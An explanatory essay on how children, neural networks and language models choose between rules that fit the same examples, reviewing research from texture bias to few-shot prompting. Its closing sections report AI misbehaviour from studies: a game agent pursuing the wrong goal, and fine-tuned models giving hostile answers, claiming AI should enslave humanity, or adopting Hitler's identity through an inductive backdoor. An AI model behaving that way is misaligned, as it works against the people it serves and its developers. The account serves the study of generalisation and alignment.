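In *Feature, Alignment, and Supervision in Category Learning*, Qiu and Leong (2026) compared 24 children aged five to seven with convolutional neural networks, which are widely used for images. Over Zoom, each child learned six invented categories defined by shape, size or surface pattern. For each category, the child saw six pairs of objects, each for six seconds. The experimenter labelled one, three or all six pairs, saying, for example, "These are both modis", and said only "Look at these!" for any others. The child then chose which of twelve new objects they thought were modis, six of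 which belonged to the category.

Half of the categories came with clear pairs. If only one object in a clear pair was a modi, the two differed only in the defining feature, and if both were modis, they had different colours. In the unclear pairs, a modi and a non-modi differed in other ways too, while two modis also had the same colour. The average scores with one and six labelled pairs were:

| Defining feature and type of pair | Children, 1 label | Children, 6 labels | Networks, 1 label | Networks, 6 labels |
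| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shape, clear | 100% | 96% | 53% | 80% |
| Shape, unclear | 79% | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| Pattern, clear | 100% | 100% | 68% | 90% |
| Pattern, unclear | 81% | 82% | 72% | 93% |
| Size, clear | 69% | 100% | 91% | 90% |
| Size, unclear | 56% | 48% | 100% | 100% |

Size was the hardest feature for the children but the easiest for the networks, whose hardest feature was shape. More labels helped the networks overall but made no reliable difference to the children, who could often learn a shape or a pattern from a single labelled pair.

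Each percentage for children is rough because it comes from only about eight of them. The children's scoring, as the paper describes it, also counts only how many of the six modis a child found, so a child who pointed at everything would get full marks, while the networks' score covers every image. During training, the networks were also given information the children didn't get, namely whether each unlabelled pair belonged to the same category. This extra information makes the two harder to compare overall, but it also makes the networks' poor results on shape more striking.

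The clear pairs helped the children. Weitnauer, Goldstone and Ritter (2023) report something similar in *Perception and Simulation During Concept Learning*, using puzzles in which people look for the difference between two sets of drawings. Putting similar drawings next to each other made the rule easier to find if they came from different sets, but harder if they came from the same set. In the factory, the worker can't tell which feature counts by comparing two perfect bleggs, but if Susan puts two objects that differ only in texture into different bins, the worker knows at once that texture matters.

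In these puzzles, people also have to discover the features for themselves. The rule may depend on whether a pile of blocks would fall over, a feature nobody would think to record before seeing the drawings. The factory worker had to do some of this too, since Susan did not mention fur in the orientation.

### Rules or remembered examples?

Psychologists disagree about what people store when they learn a category. Some think people store a rule, while others think they remember examples and compare each new object with them, much like the nearest-neighbour method.

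Participants often say they feel as if they are using a rule, and the students who sorted cartoon animals by one feature clearly were. But people also struggle to define most everyday categories, and they regard some members of a category as better examples than others, whereas under a strict definition all members would be equally good examples.

The six types of rule do not settle the dispute. In a comparison of four computer models, the one that fit best overall stores examples and learns how much attention to give each feature. Models of this kind also predict that Type II loses its advantage when the features are hard to separate.

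Goodman and colleagues reply that rules can also produce graded judgements. Their model uses many strict rules at once, gives longer ones less weight, and allows for an occasional wrong label. An object is a good example if the rules that include it have most of the weight. The weighted vote among templates worked in the same way. Another theory combines a short rule with remembered exceptions.

This dispute matters less for the factory than it seems to, because both explanations depend on people concentrating on a few features, whether by preferring short rules or by ignoring most of what they remember. That focus affects how they sort the red egg.

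### What Susan can leave out

Susan tells new workers about two features but not how to sort an object when the features conflict. A worker can often fill the gap. If the worker goes by shape, the purple egg and the red egg both belong with the bleggs. The worker also knows that things of the same kind often come in different colours, so an odd colour is easy to discount. Susan and the worker agreed about the purple egg, so she had no reason to notice the gap in her instructions.

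This doesn't work with every worker. People who sort by a single feature may choose different ones, and the model fitted to the Zendo players used colour more than twice as often as any other feature. A worker who sorts by colour will put the red egg in the rube bin. But Susan can see the mistake and will probably guess the reason, because she might have sorted by colour herself.

Susan would have more trouble with a learner whose preferences she did not share. Suppose the morning's bleggs all happen to be a little larger than the rubes. Susan has never thought of size as part of the job, and a child would probably not sort by it either, but Qiu and Leong's networks learned size from a single labelled pair. A network like that might sort correctly all morning and then put a small but otherwise typical blegg in the rube bin.

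## How neural networks choose among features that fit equally well

A network that sorts by size appears to make no mistakes until it gets a small blegg. Researchers use a *cue-conflict test* to find out which feature a network relies on. They train it on examples in which two features predict the label equally well, then test it on objects for which those features predict different labels. In the factory, they would train the network on perfect bleggs and rubes and then test it on a red egg.

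### Cats with elephant skin

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) reported the best-known test of this kind in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They used software to give the object in one picture the surface pattern of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They showed 1,280 of these pictures to people, for 300 milliseconds each, and to four networks from papers published between 2012 and 2015. The networks had learned from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

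| | Answers that followed the shape | Answers that followed the texture |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

The percentages leave out answers that matched neither the shape nor the texture. There were many of these, because the software made some pictures hard for anyone to recognise.

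Texture alone is enough to classify many of the photographs in ImageNet, which was not designed to make shape and texture equally useful. A network that could only use patches nine pixels wide had the right category among its top five guesses for 70% of the photographs. Geirhos and colleagues therefore repainted every photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which made texture useless as a clue. The nine-pixel network's score was only 10% on the repainted pictures. A ResNet-50 trained on them followed shape in 81% of its answers, compared with 22% for one trained on the original photographs. The architecture was the same, so much of the preference for texture must have come from the photographs.

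### When either feature would do

To find out what a network does when the data favour neither of two features, researchers have to build the dataset themselves. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, created 100,000 pictures that combined ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours. In one experiment, each shape in the training pictures had its own colour, so a network could predict the label from either shape or colour. After training, the researchers tested how well a linear classifier could identify each feature from the network's internal activity.

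When colour and shape went together in training, colour could be read off from the trained networks almost perfectly, but shape much less well, and in some layers less well than before training. When shape and texture went together, shape was easier to read off than texture. Untrained networks showed the same order: colour was the easiest to read off, then shape, then texture. So some features seem to be easier to read off from the start, and training builds on those.

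With these drawings, the networks relied more on shape than on texture, the opposite of what Geirhos and colleagues found. The two experiments measured different things, and a small repeating pattern in a drawing is a poorer clue than an elephant's skin. Qiu and Leong's networks showed yet another order, with size the easiest feature and shape the hardest. The claim that networks rely mainly on texture is therefore too general, because which feature they use depends on how the pictures present it.

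In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) asked how completely the winning feature displaces the others. Each picture had a handwritten digit above a photograph. A zero always came with a car and a one with a truck. A network trained only on the photographs got 95.4% right, so they were good clues by themselves. Four kinds of network trained on the combined pictures reached 100%.

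The researchers then shuffled the photographs among the test pictures, so that a zero was as likely to have a truck below it as a car. This changed neither the networks' answers nor their confidence in them. When the researchers shuffled the digits instead, the answers were no better than chance. The networks relied on the digit and ignored the photograph, even when the two disagreed.

Shah and colleagues call this *simplicity bias*, and they define simplicity by the number of cuts it takes to separate the labels. One cut is enough if small objects are rubes and large ones are bleggs, but it takes six if the labels alternate through seven bands of size. In another experiment, they gave networks a single-cut feature that predicted 95% of the labels and many seven-band features that each predicted all of them. The networks relied only on the single-cut feature and got about 95% of new examples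 right. When that feature was missing from the data, the same networks learned the seven-band features and got everything right.

The networks in that experiment got between 98% and 99.9% of their training examples right, although the feature they relied on could account for only about 95%. They had presumably memorised most of the exceptions, which doesn't help with classifying new objects.

These results are striking partly because the researchers designed the data to produce them, with one very easy feature next to some much harder ones. They proved that the same thing happens in a small network on one simple dataset, but they only conjecture that it happens in ordinary datasets. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) later defined the bias rigorously for networks with a single hidden layer.

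### Easy to use or reliable?

A network may rely on a feature because it predicts the label better or because it is easier to use, and most early experiments could not separate the two effects. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues varied them separately in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023). A feature's *predictivity* is the share of examples in which it alone gives the right label. Its *availability* is how easily a network can extract it. They built each example from two hidden numbers, one for each feature, and made one feature more available by multiplying its number by a larger factor.

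When both features were right 90% of the time, the networks favoured the more available one. They could favour it even when it was less reliable. When one feature was 64 times larger than the other but right only 85% of the time, networks relied on it more than a statistically ideal sorter would, and this over-reliance was greater in deeper networks than in shallow ones.

In pictures, a feature can become more available just by taking up more space. The researchers trained a network on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours both predicted the label. The network tended to rely on the colour of whichever shape they made larger, even when that colour was the worse guide. This may explain why networks trained to tell waterbirds from landbirds often rely on the background, which usually fills more of the picture than the bird. When the researchers made the bird larger, or removed patches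 or colour from the background, the network correctly classified more of the birds shown in the wrong surroundings.

Purely linear networks showed little of this bias. Hermann and colleagues used 3,200 examples in which the two features sometimes disagreed, which is enough to determine the best weights. If a feature then triples in size, its best weight shrinks to a third and the network sorts everything as before. The factory's linear network did sort by colour alone once somebody recorded colour as +3 and −3, but it had only two examples, and countless combinations of weights fitted both.

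### Rule or resemblance?

Suppose a network has learned that shape matters. It could apply shape as a rule, whatever else the object looks like, or it could put each object with the training examples it resembles most overall. These are the two theories psychologists have about people, and Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2022), in *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*, adapted the psychologists' methods to networks. They trained networks under three conditions. In a factory where the correct rule is "eggs are bleggs" and the test object is always a red egg, the conditions look like this:

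| Condition | Bleggs in training | Rubes in training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cue conflict | blue eggs | red cubes |
| Zero-shot | blue eggs | blue cubes |
| Partial exposure | blue eggs | blue cubes and red cubes |

The cue-conflict condition shows which feature the network learns more readily. In the zero-shot condition, the network has never seen anything red, but both kinds of learner should classify the red egg correctly. Shape is the only feature that separates the training objects, and the red egg is more like a blue egg than like a blue cube.

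Two kinds of learner respond differently to partial exposure, in which they see red cubes but no red eggs. A learner that looks for one feature to sort by now has even better evidence for shape, because both red and blue cubes are rubes, so it puts a red egg with the bleggs, as people typically would. A learner that goes by resemblance has no clear answer, because the red egg shares its shape with the blue egg and its colour with the red cube. Seeing the red cubes has made this learner less likely to sort the egg correctly.

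In one test, a network had to learn to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and the presence of the word "film" stood in for colour. In the cue-conflict condition, the network got 19.7% of the test reviews right, so it had mostly learned to look for the word. It got 84% right in the zero-shot condition but 30.1% under partial exposure.

The same thing happened with photographs of celebrities. A network trained to recognise men classified 60% of blond men correctly when its training photographs included blond women, and 75% when the researchers left those women out. Across several pairs of features, the gap was larger when the irrelevant feature was easier to learn. But a gap remained even when both features were equally easy to learn, so which feature the network learns first can't be the only cause.

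Dasgupta and colleagues also tested whether the networks were only reacting to the correlation between the two features. They trained networks on a different mixture of examples with the same correlation, and the gap disappeared. This control is weaker than it looks, because one in eight examples in the new mixture was of the kind used in the test.

Going by resemblance isn't a mistake in itself, either. The rule "only blue eggs are bleggs" also fits every object in the partial-exposure condition, so those objects don't determine whether a red egg is a blegg. If red eggs were a separate kind, a learner that extended the shape rule to them would misclassify them.

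### Why simple rules come first

Neural networks can represent very complicated rules, but they often end up with simple ones. One explanation is that many more settings of a network's weights produce simple rules than complicated ones. The factory's linear network, which has one weight for each of the five features, shows how this can happen. Suppose we set each weight at random between −1 and 1. The network puts blue things in the blegg bin, whatever their other features, if the weight on colour is positive and larger than the sum of the other four weights' absolute values. On average, this happens in one of every 240 settings. The rule "at least three of the five features" comes up in one of every 384. If all rules were equally likely, each would come up only once in 4.3 billion settings.

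Mingard and colleagues made a similar claim about deep networks in 2025. In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) summarises it as a built-in Occam's razor, a strong bias towards functions with short descriptions. Such a bias would help explain why networks generalise when they could memorise their examples.

A general preference for simple rules can't explain why a network would use "blue" rather than "egg-shaped", because the two are equally simple and come up exactly as often in the random settings. Something else, such as availability, has to determine the choice. Training also doesn't choose weights at random. Gradient descent from zero gave the factory's network the rule "at least three of the five features", although the random settings produce that rule less often than "blue".

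A newer account treats learning as compression. Imagine that the worker has to send Susan's labels to a colleague who can see the objects but not the bins. The worker could send a rule and then correct it wherever it goes wrong. A simple rule is quick to send but may need many corrections, while a better rule takes longer to send and needs fewer. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, propose that networks behave as if they were minimising the total:

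total cost = cost of the rule + (number of examples × average cost of errors per example).

Suppose that one rule costs 10 bits and 0.1 bit of corrections per object, and that a more complicated one costs 60 bits and 0.02 bit per object. (With the shortest possible code for the corrections, these are the costs of rules that missort about 1.3% and 0.2% of objects.) The totals are:

| Objects seen | Simple rule | Complicated rule |
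| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 20 bits | 62 bits |
| 625 | 72.5 bits | 72.5 bits |
| 1,000 | 110 bits | 80 bits |
| 10,000 | 1,010 bits | 260 bits |

The simple rule takes fewer bits in total for up to 625 objects, and the complicated rule takes fewer after that. The complicated rule needs a fixed 50 extra bits but saves the worker 0.08 bit per object.

If the simple rule makes no more errors in training than the complicated one, the complicated rule never makes up for its extra 50 bits. A network of this kind would therefore stay with the simpler rule even after a million objects if the belt carried only perfect bleggs and perfect rubes. If one object in 10,000 is mixed and the simple rule gets all of those wrong, a perfect rule that is 50 bits longer gives a smaller total bit count after about 34,000 objects, when the worker has seen only three or four mixed ones.

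Marty and colleagues tested the idea by training networks to classify coloured pictures of handwritten digits as below or above five. A digit's colour was an easy clue but less reliable than its shape. Networks trained on few pictures relied on colour, and those trained on more relied on shape. The researchers had separately estimated how complex each feature was and used these estimates to predict when the switch would happen. Across all their experiments, the predicted and actual switching points had a correlation of 0.976. However, the networks switched gradually, while the theory predicts a sudden switch.

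More data could also make a network generalise worse. In a second version of the task, the pictures came from several sources, each with its own link between colour and label and its own tiny marks at the edge of the picture. A network that memorised the marks could use them to identify a picture's source, which made colour a better guide to the label. With a moderate number of pictures, this benefit was too small to justify memorising the marks, and the networks used the digit. With many more pictures, they began to use the marks, which improved their accuracy but would fail on pictures from a new source.

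The correlation is impressive, but it depends on how the researchers measure a feature's complexity. They train a network on that feature alone and add up the extra bits needed to encode the correct labels using its predictions while it is still learning. A "simple" feature is therefore one that this kind of network learns quickly. The account predicts which of two features will win once someone has measured how quickly the network learns each one separately, but it doesn't explain why the network learns one faster than the other.

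### When more data is not enough

The compression account suggests that a better rule will win if there are enough examples to offset its complexity. Paren's study, from October 2026, shows when this does and doesn't happen. Paren's features are like the Type VI rule that people found hardest. Each feature is a string of ones and zeros. About half the digits matter, and the label depends on whether the number of ones among them is odd, so no single digit helps predict it. Longer strings are harder to learn, and Paren can also make a feature less reliable by adding errors.

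More examples helped the networks choose the better of two features. One feature was eight digits long and right 85% of the time, and Paren varied the length and reliability of the other. With 80,000 or more examples, both fully connected networks and transformers learned to use the better feature in every combination, even when it was longer. The transformers needed more training steps as the number of examples grew.

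The result was different with five weak features and one strong one. Each weak feature was short and right 60% of the time, and the strong one was always right. A majority vote among the weak features would be right about 68% of the time if their errors were independent, so using the strong feature would make a network much more accurate. With 8,000 examples, neither the fully connected networks nor the transformers learned to use a strong feature of 14 digits. With an unlimited supply of new examples, the fully connected networks improved, but the transformers often did worse and still failed to learn the strong feature when it was long.

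This was because the strong feature is hard to find. Until a network has almost the right set of digits, small changes to its weights bring hardly any improvement, so gradient descent has little to guide it. The feature is still short to describe. There are only 3,432 ways to choose seven digits out of 14, so anyone who knew what kind of rule it was could state it in 12 bits.

More examples can even make a network slower to find a feature. In a simpler experiment, a transformer had 10,000 training steps to learn a single 18-digit feature that was always right. With 8,000 examples, it got 76% of new cases right. With 80,000, it did no better than chance, even on its training examples. With 100,000 steps, it learned the feature perfectly from the same 80,000 examples. So whether a network moves to the better feature depends on how long it trains as well as how many examples it has.

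Paren warns against treating this as a fair comparison of the two types of network, because the transformers had about 35 times as many weights and different training settings.

### "Go right" or "get the coin"

The same ambiguity can arise when a network learns to act. In the video game CoinRun, a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained an agent by rewarding it for reaching the coin on levels where the coin was always at the far right. Going right and going for the coin therefore earned the same reward in training, just as sorting by "blue" and sorting by "egg-shaped" give the same labels on a belt without mixed objects.

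The researchers then moved the coin. The agent still ran and jumped skilfully, but it often passed the coin and carried on to the end of the level. It was pursuing something other than what its trainers wanted.

The agent may have learned "go right" because that direction is the same in every level, while the coin is small on the screen and its position varies with the layout. On the compression account, "go right" would then be the simpler rule, and adding more levels would not change that as long as the coin stayed at the end. An agent could also notice that both goals fit its training and treat both as possible, but ordinary training gives it no reason to.

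A missorted egg is one mistake, whereas an agent with the wrong goal makes a series of choices in pursuit of that goal. The agent's behaviour in training looks like evidence that its goal is to reach the coin.

### Larger networks and broader data

Most of the networks in these experiments were small by current standards, and many learned from a single narrow dataset. The problem may disappear with larger models and broader data.

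The limited evidence on network size is not encouraging. Hermann and colleagues found that depth made the bias stronger. Dasgupta and colleagues found no difference between 10-layer and 34-layer image networks in how much they relied on resemblance. In one of Paren's comparisons, a larger transformer with more examples and more training steps did worse than a smaller one, because the number of steps had increased less than the number of examples. But according to Paren, these models are small compared with the leading ones, and a trend between 10 and 34 layers is a weak basis for predicting what a model thousands of times larger will do.

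More fundamentally, size may not be enough because when two rules agree on every training example, a larger network has no more evidence about which is right than a small one. It may well have a different bias, perhaps one closer to what people want, but people would have to test it on mixed objects to find out.

Training on broader data has worked better. The repainted photographs made a network rely on shape instead of texture, and a network trained on both sets of pictures and then again on the originals also did slightly better on ordinary photographs. Marty and colleagues suggest that a network with broad earlier training has already partly learned the more complicated features, so it can switch to them after fewer examples. But broad data is not always enough. ImageNet covers a thousand categories, yet Hermann and colleagues found that networks previously trained on it were still sensitive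 to the background.

The repainted photographs worked because they broke the link between texture and label. Other kinds of variety would not have helped. If Susan adds 1,000 red and purple eggs to the morning's bleggs, a network can no longer get every label right by sorting by colour. But if all the eggs are still a little larger than the cubes, it can sort by size instead.

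## How language models extend a rule from a few examples

Most of the networks described so far started with random weights and learned from one set of examples. A language model is also a neural network, but before anyone shows it a blegg, it has already learned to predict the next word in a vast amount of text. This stage is called *pretraining*, and it makes the model like a worker who arrives after years in other factories.

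### The experienced worker

Experience affects what a learner infers from even one example. In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) imagine two learners who are told that the string "1,2 -> 3" is valid. One guesses that "3,4 -> 5" is valid because it treats the characters as numbers in order. The other guesses "3,4 -> 3" because that looks more like the example. Griffiths and colleagues argue that a pretrained network can have entirely different biases from one that starts from scratch, including biases that let it learn some rules from a few cases.

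Large language models learn from trillions of words, while people learn their language from roughly 10 million to 100 million. This difference suggests that neural networks start out without the biases that let people learn so quickly.

A learner with suitable biases can learn a rule from a few examples. Suppose all of a worker's previous factories sorted by a single feature. After seeing one perfect blegg and one perfect rube, this worker has five rules to choose from instead of a billion, and the labels of three well-chosen mixed objects are enough to identify one. If Susan counts features instead, the same three labels can mislead the worker. Trillions of words of pretraining text, like the record of nine earlier factories, cannot by themselves justify expecting the next task to be similar. Pretraining helps because the new task usually does resemble something in the text.

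A user can give a language model examples in the *prompt*, the text to which the model responds. This leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the examples have no effect on other conversations. A developer can instead *fine-tune* the model, which means continuing its training on the examples. This changes the weights, so it can affect every later conversation, including those unrelated to the examples.

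### Prompts that fit two rules

Two early studies tested the red egg's problem with prompts. *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (Tamkin, Handa and colleagues, 2022) used sentences with two features, such as "The duck is in the canyon", which mentions an animal and an outdoor location. Only one feature determined whether the label was X or Y. Each prompt contained one example of each label, and the two examples differed in both features, so they could not show which feature mattered. The instruction either included the name of that feature or replaced it with "category withheld".

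When the instruction withheld the feature, people and many of the models were right about half the time, as expected from guessing. But when the label depended on whether the sentence contained "not", people got every answer right without a hint, so they apparently found that feature more noticeable than the alternative, a proper name. When the instruction named the feature, people were almost perfect, and two large OpenAI models trained with human feedback, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, came close. The other models did poorly even with this hint.

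In another test, the researchers gave no such instruction but provided up to 20 labelled sentences. If the two features vary independently, the first sentence leaves two candidate rules, and each later sentence has an even chance of eliminating the wrong rule. An ideal learner would need three sentences on average. All the models did much worse than this, although text-davinci-002 did better than the people, who may have become tired or distracted.

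To find the source of this ability, Tamkin and colleagues fine-tuned davinci, a model without the human-feedback training, on 272 prompts from four of their six tasks. Each prompt had two competing features. The model then did about as well as text-davinci-002 on the other two tasks, whose features had not appeared in its fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on prompts in which only one feature varied brought no improvement. So practice at choosing between rules helped the model, even when the features were new.

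Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, asked which feature a model uses when the examples don't show which one determines the label. Their prompts had 16 examples. In one case, the eight with label 1 were positive film reviews and the eight with label 0 were negative restaurant reviews. They then tested the model on other combinations, such as positive restaurant reviews.

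When sorting reviews, both davinci and text-davinci-002 generally went by whether a review was positive rather than by its topic, length or punctuation. On pairs of sentences, where the usual task is to say whether the second follows from the first, text-davinci-002 tended to do that task, while the older davinci tended to use a superficial feature instead. On comments that might be toxic, neither model clearly favored one feature.

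The researchers then tried to make the models use the other feature. The table gives the results for text-davinci-002 on pairs of sentences. Each figure is the share of answers that followed the alternative feature when it conflicted with the usual one:

| Alternative feature | Ambiguous examples only | With an instruction naming it | With labels that describe it | With half the examples changed to favour it |
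| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Government text or fiction | 29% | 71% | 96% | 66% |
| Length of the second sentence | 27% | 34% | 23% | 40% |
| Negation in the second sentence | 35% | 63% | 34% | 35% |
| Words shared by both sentences | 39% | 35% | 36% | 52% |

An instruction was enough to make the model sort by type of text, but it had little effect on sorting by length and did not make the model more likely to sort by shared words. Instructions did not help the older davinci model on average.

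In the last column, eight of the 16 examples contradicted the usual task, so a learner that crossed out every inconsistent rule would have rejected that task. The model still followed length in only 40% of its answers, which shows how strong a preference can be. Si and colleagues suggest that models may partly use examples to recognise a task they already know, and rely less on the labels than an ordinary learner would. An experienced worker can make the same mistake by deciding within minutes that the factory sorts by colour and not checking again.

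Both studies used models that are now several generations old. A more recent study, *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026), examines how ambiguous examples affect a model's internal activity. "Gmail: Google" pairs a product with its producer. In "Hwasong-6: North Korea", the product is a missile, and North Korea could be read as either its producer or its country. When the prompt contained ambiguous pairs like this, the internal signal for "producer" weakened and the parts of the network that handle "country" also became active. This suggests that the two readings compete within the model, which would help explain why a small change to the prompt can change the answer.

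It is easy to create this kind of ambiguity by accident. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) gives the example of English words paired with Japanese translations that would also be correct in Chinese. A user who picked those words would have no reason to notice that the list was ambiguous.

### Looking for the rule

When a prompt's examples are fixed, the model has only the ones the user chose. Other researchers let it test more examples, as in Wason's game with the numbers 2, 4, 6.

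In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models a set of three numbers that fitted several rules. For example, −9, 55, −71 are all odd, the middle number is the largest, the signs are mixed, and at least one number is a multiple of three. Each model could propose up to 45 more sets and was told whether each one fitted the hidden rule. The success rate ranged from 6% for the weakest model to 73% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

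The models mostly proposed numbers that fitted their current guess, as people do. Those that more often tried to disprove their guess found the rule more often. For the six models that wrote out their reasoning first, two prompts designed to encourage counterexamples raised the average success rate from 42% to about 56%. The first prompt told the model to propose a set opposite to the last one in some respect. The second told it to look for two rules at once, the hidden one and its complement. With the second prompt, the average for the five models that answered without reasoning fell from 19% to 13%.

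*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) replaced the numbers in Wason's game with words, partly because models have probably read about the original. A typical game starts with two mammals and a bird (a pocketed bat, a tarsier and a skimmer), and the hidden category is "animals". A player who suspects "vertebrates" and proposes only vertebrates will never find out that insects also count. OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Chat, the best of twelve models, found the category in 75 of 100 games. About 27% of its tests were of things that fitted its own guess. For the models trained to follow instructions without extended reasoning, the share was 66% to 82%, and none of them won more than 41 games.

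The games make this habit look worse than it is, because Bertolazzi and colleagues chose starting words that suggest a category narrower than the hidden one. The habit Navarro and Perfors defended works worst in this situation, which also arises in Wason's game.

Choosing good tests is a separate skill from predicting labels. In *Playing ZendoWorld* (2026), the player builds arrangements of coloured blocks to discover a rule about them. A program based on GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, won 44.5% of its games, but its tests were nearly uninformative. People won 73.3% of theirs, though they played only some of the 22 games. They predicted the labels correctly only 53.9% of the time, which may reflect good play, since the most useful arrangement to test is one whose label the player can't predict.

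The strongest program in that study won 95.5% of its games because it already had a language for describing the rules. It failed on only one rule, which this language could not express.

In *Can LLMs Play the Game of Science?*, a study from the AI company Hugging Face, Louapre (2026) tested language models with the card game Eleusis, in which a secret rule decides which cards a player may add to a row. Each model played three games with each of 26 rules and could guess the rule at any time. It lost one point for each turn it waited and two for each wrong guess, so guessing was worthwhile if the chance of being right was above two thirds. But when models reported 80% confidence, they were often right only about 20% of the time. At that accuracy, a guess that seemed to gain 0.4 points on average would actually lose 1.4. Two versions of GPT-5.2 were much better calibrated, but they waited several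 turns after finding the rule before announcing it.

The scoring accounts for underdetermination. Suppose the rule is "same colour as the previous card" and the first card is red. From then on, only red cards can be accepted, so no test could distinguish this rule from "only red cards", and Louapre counts both as correct.

### What kind of rule comes to mind

Eleusis also shows that experience affects which rules models find. "Only jacks, queens and kings" and "only aces, twos and threes" take equally long computer programs to express, but models found the first more easily because face cards are a familiar category. This resembles Goodman's entrenchment more than a preference for short programs.

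Other tests also find that models have no strong preference for the shortest rule. *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* (2025) reports that models often explain all the observations without finding the simplest explanation. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) finds that a model can match people's success at sorting objects by rules made of "and", "or" and "not", but describes these rules at greater length than a Bayesian learner would. For rules that need words like "every" or "some", the model wrote long chains of "and" and "or" instead.

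A model's description of its rule may also differ from the rule it follows. In that last study, the rules the model wrote down might not have matched how it had sorted the objects, just as Susan's definition of a blegg doesn't match how she sorts purple eggs. Giving a model a red egg to sort is therefore a better way to find out which feature it uses than asking it.

### Puzzles with one right answer

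None of these studies tested the leading models of autumn 2026, which have improved very quickly on some well-known puzzles. Each puzzle in the ARC-AGI benchmarks has a hidden rule. In the first two versions, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, and must work out how the first grid in each pair becomes the second and apply the same change to a new grid. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its GPT-6 Astra model scored 95.0% on the second version, ARC-AGI-2.

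In ARC-AGI-3, the solver has to explore small interactive environments to discover how they work. The best score at its release in March 2026 was about 0.5%. In September, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, measured 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra with its standard software and 99.9% with software that uses features designed by OpenAI. So the earlier studies don't show that language models are unable to discover hidden rules.

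But success at these puzzles doesn't show how a model will sort a red egg. A grid puzzle has one right answer only because its designers expect solvers to find the same rule natural. So a score of 95% is good evidence that a model shares the designers' preferences on puzzles where one rule stands out. After a morning of perfect bleggs and rubes, "blue things" and "egg-shaped things" stand out equally, so two models that both score 95% could still put the red egg in different bins.

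Tests like these also give a model no credit for identifying several rules that fit. One prompt in *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (2025) asks the model to infer a game's rule from a transcript and forbids it to say "perhaps" or "it might be". This makes the answers easier to mark, but a model that correctly identifies two possible rules can give only one.

*Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) tests four models on questions that have no determined answer. For example, if someone prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to dates, the ranking doesn't determine whether they would rather have an apple and a date or a banana and a cherry. On almost every such comparison, all four models chose the pair with the single best item, here the apple and the date. That choice depends on an assumption that the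 user had not stated and the models did not mention.

### From narrow examples to broad habits

Fine-tuning makes such assumptions more consequential, because they then affect the model's answers in other conversations. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning it. The researchers then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these questions, about 20% of its answers were harmful or hostile, including claims that AI should enslave humanity. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

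The training examples fit both a narrow rule, "write insecure code", and a broad one, "act against people's interests". If the examples were random draws from everything the rule covers, the size principle would overwhelmingly favour the narrow rule, because all 6,000 were about code. The model still sometimes behaved as if it had learned the broad one.

Two control groups did not change in this way: models fine-tuned on secure code, and models fine-tuned on insecure code that the user had requested for a computer security class. The requested code had the same kind of flaws as the code that caused the change, so learning to write such flaws was not enough to cause it. The change seems to have depended on what the examples implied about the assistant's intentions. Still, most of the changed model's answers to the selected questions were unobjectionable, so fine-tuning had not simply replaced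 one character with another.

Harmless examples can have equally surprising effects. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned a model to give outdated names for bird species. It then sometimes behaved as if it were living in the 19th century, for example by naming the electric telegraph as an important recent invention. They also fine-tuned a model on 90 innocuous answers about matters such as favourite music, each of which was true of Adolf Hitler, though none identified him on its own. The model adopted his identity and gave harmful answers on other subjects.

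In both cases the model seems to have generalized from an explanation of the examples. Old bird names make sense in an old book, and a person who gives those 90 answers is probably Hitler. A reader might draw the same conclusions. The mistake was to treat them as instructions about how to behave everywhere, when the developer might have wanted only the bird names.

In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues studied why the broad rule is easier to learn, using models fine-tuned on bad medical advice. To produce a model that gave bad advice only about medicine, they had to penalise it for changing its answers on other subjects. When they removed the penalty and continued the training, the model drifted back towards being harmful in general. The broad solution fitted the training examples with a smaller change to the weights, and random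 changes to the weights degraded it less.

Similarly, the factory's linear network kept sorting by colour if it had started out sorting by colour. A language model's training text describes many malicious people, so the model may need only a small adjustment to imitate one in general. To confine the malice to medicine, it would have to learn an extra condition, which the training examples never reward. This explanation fits the experiments well, but it doesn't explain how pretraining stores the concept of a malicious person in such an accessible form.

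### Is this still inductive bias?

Some researchers doubt that "inductive bias" is the right term for such effects. They associate the term with low-level tendencies, such as a network's preference for colour over shape, rather than with whether a model becomes hostile or secretly works against its developers. One alternative is *generalisation propensity*, a tendency to learn one pattern of behaviour over another when both do about equally well in training.

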